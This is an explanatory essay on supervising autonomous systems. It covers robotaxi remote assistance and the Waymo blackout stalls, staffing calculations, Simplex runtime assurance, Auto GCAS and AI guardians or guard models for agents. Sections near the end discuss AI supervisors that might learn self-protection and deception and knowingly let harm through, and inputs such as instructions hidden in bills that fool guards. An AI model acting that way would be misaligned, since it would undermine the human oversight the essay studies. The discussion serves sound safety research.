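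A rule requiring remote approval also has to cover a lost connection. Suppose a car hits someone, stops and asks for permission to move, and then the connection fails. If its lost-connection timer makes it pull over after 30 seconds, the car will repeat Cruise's mistake. After a collision, silence from the remote centre should therefore never count as permission. The car should stay still until someone has checked around and under it, unless staying put is clearly more dangerous, for example because it is on fire.

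People at the scene also need a control that works without the network. About eight minutes after the Cruise crash, emergency workers used the car's connection to ask remote staff to keep the car still. Without that connection, they would have needed a switch on the car.

### AI as the fallback operator

Some systems cannot simply stop and wait. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical automated port that loses contact with its human supervisors while several container ships are approaching. If the port's software pauses all docking, ships queue up and waste fuel. If it keeps to the schedule, it may ignore worsening weather or a ship with an emergency. The paper proposes that an AI system should temporarily take over as operator, changing the docking order or rerouting ships until people can return.

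This AI system has to be on the port's side of the broken connection, or it will be cut off along with the humans. It also needs some independence from the port's ordinary software. If that software is just given more authority when the humans lose contact, it can make decisions in their place, but this adds no second check on its mistakes.

The proposal also gives the AI system its greatest freedom when nobody can watch it, and an attacker might cut the connection for that reason. A port could guard against this by deciding in advance which extra powers the system gets. For example, the system might be free to delay ships or send them to a waiting area, but not to bring one into a berth when a key sensor has failed. The invoice agent needs even less freedom, because it can hold nearly every payment if it loses contact with its supervisor. A fallback operator might release only small, regular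 payments to suppliers the firm has paid before.

Jacobsen and colleagues want control to shift gradually. The AI system should signal that it is taking over, and later prepare people to resume control. After reconnecting, it should report how certain it was of its decisions and flag those based on incomplete data, such as a rerouting without a weather report. It should also provide a log that operators can use to review its actions and adjust or reverse them. The researchers propose these as directions for research and have not yet shown that such a handover makes a port safer.

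A returning supervisor would first need to see where each ship is, what the AI system is about to do, and which decisions cannot wait. Porathe proposes a similar display for ships, with a countdown to when the software will carry out a stated action unless the operator chooses another. The AI system should keep operating until a named person accepts control, because the connection may return before anyone is ready.

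The full log should include raw recordings as well as the AI system's summary. After the Cruise crash, the car automatically sent the remote centre a three-second video of the collision and later a 14-second one, but neither showed the dragging. Remote staff had seen the car pulling over, but according to an investigation report filed by Cruise (2024), word of the dragging did not spread across the company until 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, when an engineering director examined the technical data. An AI operator that misunderstood an emergency could leave the same gap in its report because it would fail to identify which part of the recording mattered.

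## Staffing a remote centre for ordinary days and emergencies

A vehicle's connection to a remote centre is of little use if no operator is free to answer. Companies keep costs down by having each operator serve many vehicles, which works as long as the vehicles need help at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused Waymo's cars to send requests for help faster than its staff could answer them, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited.

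### How one operator can serve many cars

Suppose a car needs 20 seconds of help an hour. An operator who served only that car would be idle more than 99% of the time, so it is much cheaper for a group of operators to share a fleet.

Waymo reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The agents work at four sites in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. According to the company's letter to Senator Markey, an agent typically spends seconds on a request, then returns to a shared pool to wait for the next one.

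The ratio is only a rough guide to how busy the agents are, because some vehicles are always parked or charging and not every agent can answer every kind of request. Waymo treats its detailed ratios as confidential. The website Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though they have since relaxed this rule.

Human Progress also argues that Waymo's ratio shows its cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is probably true, but the cars could still request help often. At an assumed 20 seconds per request, 70 agents working without pause could answer 12,600 requests an hour. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour, so the agents could answer one request for every 1.9 miles driven.

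This ratio is also possible only because the agents wait for requests. An agent who had to watch 43 cars for danger, spending five seconds on each, would check each car only once every three and a half minutes, even if their attention never lapsed.

### The queueing calculation

Let λ (lambda) be the number of requests that arrive each second, and S the average number of seconds an agent spends on each. The average number of agents needed at any moment is

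q = λS

If q is greater than the number of agents, c, a queue builds up for as long as the surge lasts. If q is smaller, the centre still needs some spare agents, because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. The Erlang-B formula, which engineers first used for telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a new request finds every agent busy, assuming that such requests go away rather than wait:

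B = (qᶜ/c!) ÷ (1 + q + q²/2! + … + qᶜ/c!)

A large centre needs roughly q + x√q agents, where q is the workload and x depends on how often the company will accept having no agent free when a request arrives. The number of spare agents, x√q, grows only with the square root of the workload, so a large centre needs proportionally fewer of them than a small one.

Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, used this model to estimate staffing for 52 American metropolitan areas. They assumed that a tenth of vehicles were driverless, that each needed help once per 11,000 miles, and that a remote driver spent 10 minutes on each case. They calculated how many remote drivers were needed for one to be free for 99.9% of requests at the busiest hour. The table shows three of their results, along with the average number of busy drivers, which is calculated from their figures.

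| Metropolitan area | Average number busy | Remote drivers needed | If requests are bursty | If requests are highly bursty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 78 | 103 | 111 | 122 |
| San Francisco | 24 | 40 | 44 | 51 |
| Rochester | 6 | 15 | 17 | 20 |

New York needs about a third more remote drivers than are busy on average, while Rochester, a smaller city, needs more than twice the average number busy there. A company can therefore manage with fewer staff by merging small centres or letting distant ones share their work.

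Hampshire and colleagues also claim that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers, which is hard to reconcile with their table. New York's 103 remote drivers would serve about 9.4 billion driverless miles a year, or 91 million miles each. That is as much as 6,700 average Americans drive, and each post would need several employees to fill it around the clock.

The bigger uncertainty is how often cars need help. Hampshire and colleagues assumed one request per 11,000 miles, the lowest rate at which any company reported its test cars disengaging from self-driving in California in 2018. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) cites one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles for Cruise's cars in San Francisco. Even if each intervention took 20 seconds rather than 10 minutes, the workload per mile would be 70 to 150 times what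 Hampshire and colleagues assumed. Their study is therefore more useful for showing how staffing grows with a fleet than for setting the number of staff.

The formula also leaves out the time an operator loses switching between vehicles. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of operators who handled requests from several vehicles at once, lists this among the open problems. If each switch took five seconds, an operator who needed 20 seconds per request would answer a fifth fewer requests in the same time.

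#### When requests arrive together

The basic formula assumes that cars request help independently of one another. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree, which could lead several cars to request help within minutes. Their bursty columns allow for this by assuming that the variance of the number of simultaneous requests is two or four times the mean, rather than equal to it. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw and Hampshire, 2019) studies the same staffing problem, including the trade-off between the number of agents and the reliability of the centre.

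Even the highly bursty column describes fairly small events. In a standard model, its variance of four times the mean corresponds to cars always asking for help in groups of seven. A power cut or an earthquake could cause hundreds of cars to ask for help at once.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) shows how far emergency demand could exceed ordinary staffing. It cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. But an emergency order for vehicles to stop could produce 147,000 requests at once. At five minutes per vehicle, clearing them would take almost 40 minutes, even with every operator on duty.

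### A surge in numbers

Suppose 70 agents each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 3.5 requests a second. During a blackout in the city, each car there sends another request 90 seconds after its last one was answered, when it reaches another dark traffic light.

If 300 cars are in the area, they send about 2.7 requests a second. That keeps 55 of the agents busy, and almost every car gets an agent immediately. With enough cars to keep all 70 agents busy, the average wait is about

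W = NS/c − Z − S

where N is the number of cars and Z is the 90 seconds between an answer and the next request.

| Cars in the blackout | Average wait for an agent | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 500 | 33 seconds | 115 |
| 800 | 119 seconds | 415 |

The limit is about 385 cars. Above that, every extra car makes all the others wait longer, and with 800 cars more than half the fleet is standing in the queue. (The wait levels off at two minutes only because a waiting car asks no further questions. If stopped cars blocked others, which then asked for help too, it would grow.)

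Waiting times give a company little warning that its remote centre is nearing its limit. With 300 cars nobody notices a delay, but a 28% increase uses up all the spare capacity. A supervisor at the centre should therefore watch how many agents are busy and act well before a queue forms.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars went through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it should go.

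Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services:

- **Noon:** Some traffic lights were out, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- **About 3 p.m.:** Waymo began recalling cars to their depot because its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.:** Requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions, waiting.
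- **About 5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park cars or bring them back.

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car needed outside help to proceed. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but many cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo says ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops.

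In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. That is reassuring about the software, but it is a poor measure of the disruption, since a car can block a junction for a long time before driving away. SFCTA reports that Waymo would not tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and emergency workers moved two of them.

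#### What happened to the emergency services

According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

City staff also struggled to reach Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that they had called the company's first-responder hotline 31 times and that one person had spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The mayor eventually had to contact Waymo's executives himself. Carroll said that emergency workers were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, which could delay their response to life-threatening calls.

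Waymo apologised at the hearing and called its delay in setting up clear communication with the city unacceptable. It said it had not cancelled trips in progress because its policy was to get riders safely to their destinations. Carroll said the trouble with the cars began almost immediately, but Waymo dates it to about five hours after the first signals failed.

#### How a safety check stopped the cars

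In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that its cars may ask for help even when they can confidently proceed, and calls this "a helpful safety redundancy". According to its filing, a car at a dark traffic signal waits until an agent has dealt with its request. The car then needs the agent's approval, though Waymo calls it advice, so it stays where it is if nobody answers, even if it could have crossed safely by itself.

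Asking a remote agent for a second opinion is a sensible precaution for one car on a quiet evening. The blackout made the cars ask for second opinions but also made those opinions unavailable, and waiting was no longer harmless. This resembles a common-cause failure, although the agents were outside the city and still had power.

The check's safety benefit is hard to judge because Waymo has not published how often its agents told a car not to cross. The confirmations may have prevented serious crashes if agents stopped even a few cars from driving into fast cross traffic. But if agents nearly always approved the crossing, the check's drawbacks that night far outweighed its benefits.

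The number of agents may not have been the only problem. If each of the 7,000 crossings that day had needed one 20-second answer, the total would have been 39 hours of work, or about 33 minutes for 70 agents working at once. But the requests were probably concentrated in the early evening, and the agents also had other cities to serve. Cars may also have asked more than once per crossing, or answers may have taken much longer than 20 seconds.

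Another possible cause is how Waymo managed the queue. Smith, a law scholar, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests could have made delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would explain. Smith also noticed that some cars were blocking one another. In such a jam, the car that has waited longest may be unable to move until an agent helps a different one, so answering requests in order of arrival can waste the agents' time.

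#### The critics and the regulators

Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. The suspension was late, but the rule that kept cars waiting was part of their design, so better management would have solved only part of the problem.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and formerly advised the US road safety regulator, focused on staffing. According to the Cyprus Mail, she wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and ensure there are backup operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman argued that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman warned that an earthquake would have been much worse.

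Waymo at first refused to tell the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). It disclosed the stops three weeks later, but said the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC to address in its rulemaking. A proposed decision in that rulemaking, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers matters such as permits and airports but has no section on the blackout. The CPUC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles both said they were looking into the stoppage, but neither appears to have published findings on its cause.

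### Stoppages since then

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, where the company had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*). Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*).

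*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the Wuhan stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which made the cars stop where they were. It says that other vehicles ran into some of them, and that the emergency button and telephone in the cars did not bring effective help. Extra remote staff could not have connected to cars that had lost contact. The commentary adds that a draft national standard would require the car's own system to respond reasonably when communication or remote assistance fails. China resumed authorising robotaxis in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

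San Francisco had more trouble on July 4, 2026, when over 100,000 people came to watch fireworks. Several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes, and some reportedly ran out of battery, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours. The mayor then asked the state to require companies to keep disabled vehicles out of traffic lanes, adapt their service during emergencies and share live data with the city.

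Waymo acted earlier when a storm flooded streets on November 18, 2026, reducing its fleet in advance based on the forecast and pausing service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can need help at once, but it doesn't help cars already on flooded streets.

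### Planning for the next surge

The table applies five remedies to the example of 800 cars and 70 agents, in which the average wait was 119 seconds.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cars ask a third as often | Almost no waiting | Most crossings lose their second check |
| 35 reserve agents join | The wait falls to 42 seconds | Trained people must be available within minutes |
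| Agents answer urgent requests first | A few urgent cars wait under a second; the average stays the same | Someone must know which cars are urgent |
| One command tells all cars how to treat dark signals | These requests stop | One wrong command affects every car |
| Local crews collect stuck cars | No effect on the wait, but clears cars that cannot move | Crews can get stuck in traffic |

Waymo has mostly chosen to reduce requests. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the March hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

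One instruction from a person to all the cars is probably the best remedy for a blackout, because hundreds of them were sending almost the same question. But it replaces many separate checks with a single decision, and an instruction to treat every dark signal as a four-way stop could be wrong at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic, as officers did that day. The cars should still request help when a junction looks unusual in any way besides the dark signal, and the instruction should expire unless someone renews it.

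Staff can also use a group command to shrink the fleet. In the example, taking 415 of the 800 cars off the road would leave the limit of 385. It is better to do this early, while cars can still reach a quiet street, because a car already stuck at a junction may have nowhere to go. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time, and that it can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. Tying the number of cars to the number of free agents is a sensible rule for any fleet.

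Reserve staff are the most flexible remedy because they can handle an emergency that nobody foresaw, but they are expensive. To make waiting rare with 800 cars, the centre would need about 165 agents, more than double its normal number. A company could reduce the cost by training office staff to answer simple requests, but they would need regular practice. Waymo can shift work between its four sites, which helps if one of them loses power but helps much less when agents at every site are busy. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not say at the hearing when it would have enough capacity to ensure faster responses.

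Ranking requests takes few resources and protects the people with most to lose from a delay. Waymo told the city that it had created a system for triaging problems. However, a car may not detect that the vehicle behind it is an ambulance, so the system also needs information from dispatchers, who could mark an address on a shared map to have the nearest cars moved first. The first responders' hotline should have its own staff, so that a surge in requests from cars cannot keep a fire crew on hold.

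Some cars will need a person on the spot. Waymo has its own roadside team and local towing partners but refuses to say how often they have had to step in, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). If each of the 63 retrievals in the blackout had taken a crew 45 minutes, ten crews would have needed almost five hours, and longer in gridlock. Placing crews around the city before a storm or a fireworks show would shorten their journeys, and putting some on motorcycles would let them reach stuck cars that tow trucks cannot.

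## Using one AI system to supervise another

A robotaxi company can hire more people to help its cars, but it is impractical to have people check everything a busy AI agent does. Suppose the invoice agent works for a large firm and pays 10,000 bills a day. If a person took two minutes to check each bill, the firm would need 42 people working eight-hour days, and they would redo much of the work the agent was meant to save. Some agents also act faster than anyone can read. The firm could instead use an AI supervisor, a second AI system that can block, pause or redirect the first.

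### Should people supervise AI at all?

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, argue that human supervision suits modern AI systems poorly. They write mainly about military uses of foundation models, which are large models trained on vast amounts of data and adapted to many tasks. Some of their reasons apply to any automation, such as supervisors losing track of what is happening or trusting the machine too much. Others are specific to foundation models, which process more information than a person can follow. These models behave unpredictably, so a supervisor may not know what normal behaviour looks like. They are also poor at detecting when a task is beyond their abilities, so they may not signal that they need help.

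Tsamados and colleagues prefer human–machine teaming, in which people and AI systems work on a task together and change who does what as they go. They call this "positive control" because people shape the system's behaviour throughout, whereas a supervisor exercises "negative control" by correcting the system when something goes wrong. A clerk who worked through the hard bills with the invoice agent every day might learn its usual behaviour and notice when it acted oddly.

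The evidence for teaming is limited. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies, most of which used laboratory simulations and computer games. They accept that supervision could become the main approach again if AI systems became more predictable and easier to explain. Manheim and Homewood criticise them for concentrating on controlling a system while it is running, which is often infeasible, and so not addressing oversight.

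Teaming is also a poor substitute for a backup. A clerk who helped the agent reach a decision can't check it independently, and a clerk who took part in 10,000 decisions a day would have as little time for each as one who checked them all. Good teamwork might reduce the number of bad payments, but something would still have to stop those that remained. Bryson (2026), in *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary*, argues that people can keep control of AI. For the invoice agent, this is most realistic if software checks every payment and passes only a few to a person.

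### A simple guard for a complex controller

Engineers have long had to make systems safe when one part is untrustworthy. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe however often they press the button.

Sha's clearest illustration is sorting a list. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to prove correct, and a slow one that has been proven correct. The fast program runs first. A small, proven component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, and it is usually ready quickly.

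It is easy to check that a list is in order, but often impossible to check that a steering command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore checks something easier, which is whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. It works in three steps:

1. A complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified, runs the system.
2. A simple monitor checks whether the next command would take the system outside the region where a simple, trusted controller could keep it safe.
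3. If it would, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. Otherwise the complex controller gets the benefit of the doubt.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar idea. Its normal flight control software is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions the older laws can handle.

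#### Where to draw the boundary

The monitor has to act before the danger arrives. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. A state is safe only if the backup controller can prevent a collision from then on. If a car can brake at a m/s² and is d metres from a wall, its highest safe speed is

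v = √(2ad)

With braking of 6 m/s² and 30 metres to spare, that is 19 metres per second, or 68 km/h.

The monitor also needs a margin because it checks only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of shrinking the safe region by the most the system could change before the next check. At 19 metres per second and ten checks a second, the car covers 1.9 metres between checks, so the monitor should treat the wall as about two metres closer than it is.

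Engineers may be unable to calculate the whole safe region of a complicated system in advance. The monitor can instead keep simulating the backup manoeuvre from the system's current state, and step in just before the manoeuvre would no longer work. The manoeuvre must end in a state the system can maintain, such as a car stopping, an aeroplane circling or a spacecraft entering a safe orbit.

This arrangement is attractive for AI because the monitor does not depend on how the complex controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not verify the monitor again each time they change the complex controller. A company could update its driving software every week and keep the same monitor. They warn, however, that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller.

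The two also have to be separate in practice. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the simple controller, that protection is lost. Sha suggests putting the trusted part on its own chip, where operating system faults cannot reach it.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

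Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. A well-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014. It monitors a human pilot rather than an AI system but works on the same principle.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" over the radio three times, with growing alarm. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected an imminent crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

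The instructor noticed the problem promptly but could only talk to the pilot, who was unconscious. Even a remote control link might not have been quick enough, because the aircraft was losing over 900 feet a second and would have fallen another 450 feet during a half-second delay. A supervisor for this kind of failure therefore has to be on board.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because the company counted later. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. If it also prevented 98% of the resulting deaths, F-16 pilot deaths would fall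 by nearly three-quarters.

The number of rescues is impressive, but it leaves out failures to act and needless pull-ups. A needless pull-up could ruin a low-level mission and make pilots distrust the system. The Air Force therefore required that it activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, according to Air Combat Command. Pilots can also override it, Defence Blog reports. This protects them from the system's mistakes, although a disoriented pilot could also override a correct pull-up.

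### Why payments are harder than flight paths

Avoiding the ground is an almost ideal task for a simple monitor. The terrain is mapped, a few numbers describe the aircraft's position and motion, and the monitor can use physics to predict the aircraft's path. Pulling up is nearly always the right response.

Most tasks are less convenient. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the method to systems that use deep learning and explains that engineers must design the switching rule for each use. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) adds that a good rule requires knowing the region from which the backup controller can recover.

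No one knows how to calculate such a region for a written answer. The advice "double the dose" could be right for one patient and fatal for another. No sensor can measure how close the words are to causing harm, because that depends on who reads them and what that person does next.

The invoice agent falls between these cases. Its simple controller is excellent because it only has to hold the payment. The boundary is the hard part, because whether a bill is genuine may depend on whether someone delivered 40 chairs last Tuesday, which no formula can determine.

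The firm can still use Sha's idea and ask whether it could recover from a mistake. Suppose it could absorb a loss of $100,000. A small program could add up each week's payments to suppliers that the firm has never used before, and freeze any payment that would push the total above $100,000. The program would not understand the bills and would let small frauds through, but it would limit what new fake suppliers could steal in a week.

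### AI guardians

The supervisor needs some understanding of business to judge the bill itself. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) suggested that AI systems may need a "meta-level process" that continually checks whether their behaviour matches the designers' intentions and intervenes or raises an alert if it does not. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed a family of such systems, which they called AI guardians, in "Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values" (*Communications of the ACM*, 2016).

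Etzioni and Etzioni conclude in *Keeping AI Legal* that auditors, inspectors and police cannot make sure AI systems obey the law without help from other AI programs. Their reasons are that these systems may keep learning after release and drift from their programmers' guidelines, are often too opaque for people to inspect, and make more and more choices alone.

Only some of the proposed guardians would be remote supervisors. An "interrogator" might investigate why a company's drones kept crashing, and an "auditor" might review a hospital system's treatment decisions. Both would work after the event, so Manheim and Homewood would call this oversight rather than control. A "monitor" would travel with a self-driving car and stop it from learning to speed by copying other drivers. An "enforcer" might warn a military contractor about weak cyber defences and, if the contractor ignored the warning,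 alert clients or suspend the contractor's clearance. An "ethics bot" would work out its owner's values from their past behaviour and steer their devices to match, for example by choosing green investments.

The Etzionis argued that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system cannot outwit it. They compared it to a circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the electrical system it protects. The comparison works well for a monitor that enforces speed limits, since speed, like current, can be checked against a known limit. It works less well for fraud, because a guardian with less knowledge of invoices than the agent would probably miss many of the forgeries that fooled the agent.

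Their article called for research rather than proposing a design. As an example of machines acting against people's wishes, it cites automatic emergency brakes. Drivers complained that the brakes stopped their cars suddenly for no reason and endangered the cars behind. An emergency brake is a kind of guardian that watches the driver, so the example also shows that guardians can cause trouble.

### A supervisor without goals

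Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, worry that an AI supervisor might have aims of its own. They argue that AI systems trained to achieve goals or imitate people may also learn to protect themselves and deceive others. Such a supervisor could deliberately allow harmful actions.

Their alternative is "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with an accurate measure of uncertainty. To supervise an AI agent, it would estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible reading of the rule, and block the action if that chance is too high. It could also pass doubtful cases to people.

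For example, the invoice agent might have a rule to pay only for finished work. This could mean that a signed delivery note is enough, or, more strictly, that a manager must also confirm that the work is complete. A bill with a delivery note but no confirmation breaks the rule on the stricter reading, so Scientist AI would probably block it. This caution would hold up many genuine bills if the firm wrote its rules vaguely.

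#### The 2026 safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea in much more detail. The system it describes learns from data that separates facts from claims, a distinction an invoice supervisor also needs to make. If a bill is for $8,000, it is a fact that someone wrote "$8,000 is owed", but the firm may not owe the money. The system has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true and consider other reasons why someone might have written it, such as fraud.

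Training never rewards the system for what happens after people use its predictions, so it should have no reason to steer events. The guardrail then compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. It measures each risk in log-odds, which for a probability p is

ln(p/(1 − p))

Suppose paying a bill has a 2% chance of causing serious harm and holding it has a 0.1% chance. The log-odds are −3.9 and −6.9, a difference of 3. If the firm's threshold were 2, the guardrail would block the payment. The comparison is useful when waiting is also dangerous. If holding the payment had a 1% chance of causing harm, perhaps because a hospital would lose its oxygen supply, the difference would be only 0.7 and the payment would go through.

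Could training produce a dangerous predictor by accident? Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of this is at most

C × R

The paper first groups possible predictors by how well they do in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. As a made-up example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both R and C should be small, because a major disaster would require many coordinated wrong answers and nothing in training rewards that coordination.

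The argument is a serious answer to the fear of a scheming supervisor, but it does not cover the failures that would trouble the invoice firm most. It excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it offers no protection against a single convincing forgery. It also excludes inputs designed to fool the system, such as instructions hidden in a bill. The paper sets requirements for separating facts from claims but does not provide a finished algorithm.

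### Language models as guards

Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing large language models as guards until Scientist AI is ready. Researchers have already built many "guard models" for AI agents. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes several, which differ in what they check and when. The last column of the table shows how each approach might apply to the invoice agent.

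| System | What it does | With the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe | Flags a request to help with fraud |
| GuardAgent | Runs executable checks of behaviour against safety requirements | Tests whether the amount matches the order |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | Monitors safety in real time with lightweight models | Notices a suspicious series of steps |
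| ToolSafe | Gives guidance before a proposed action is carried out | Warns the agent before it instructs the bank |

A guard can review a draft report after the agent has written it, but it should review a bank transfer before the agent sends it and be able to hold it.

A guard that looks only for attackers will miss many other failures. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* mentions SusVibes, a test of AI coding agents in which the agents' programs often did what users wanted but contained security holes, even though nobody had tricked the agents. The paper itself is about duties that an agent fails to carry out. If the invoice agent never pays the electricity bill, the guard has no payment to examine, so it would need its own list of bills and due dates to notice the omission.

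#### Judgement and fixed rules

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes "neural" guardrails, which typically use a language model as a judge, from "symbolic" ones, which enforce fixed rules. A language model can make unsafe actions less likely but cannot rule them out. Fixed rules can provide guarantees, but only for the kinds of requirements they cover, and according to the paper, it is unclear whether existing rules cover the requirements that arise in practice. A rule against paying unlisted accounts therefore works well alongside a language model, which can flag a bill for 400 chairs as strange for an office of 30 people.

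*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guard deciding which programs an agent may run can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. A perfect guard could be used to decide whether any given program is dangerous, and mathematicians have shown that no algorithm can always do this for behaviour of this kind. The paper also proves that a finite blacklist can never be enough, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

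A guard can still stop every dangerous program if it also stops some harmless ones, and the trivial way to do this is to block everything. The proof also concerns the behaviour of arbitrary programs, which is much harder to check than whether an account number is on a list. The firm can therefore make the invoice agent safer by allowing it only a few simple kinds of action.

### Who supervises the supervisor?

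If AI systems need supervision because they make mistakes, an AI supervisor seems to need a supervisor too, and so on without end. The Etzionis answered that people should have the final say, and that every AI system, including the guardians, should have an off switch. This settles who is in charge, but a switch helps only if someone notices that the guardian has failed. The invoice agent should also stop whenever its guardian does, because otherwise switching off the guardian would leave the agent free to pay anything.

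Washington Free Beacon's *Experts* reports a suggestion to make guardians' software and inputs public so that anyone can check them. This could work well for a short set of rules, but it would help less with a large language model, whose behaviour is hard to predict even with full access. Publishing the software and inputs could also show fraudsters where the gaps are.

Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a second copy of Scientist AI could guard the first. But the copies would probably share many errors, and the 2026 safety argument leaves open whether its conclusions hold when several predictors interact. *AI Safety* (2026) instead recommends surrounding Scientist AI with varied and partly independent controls.

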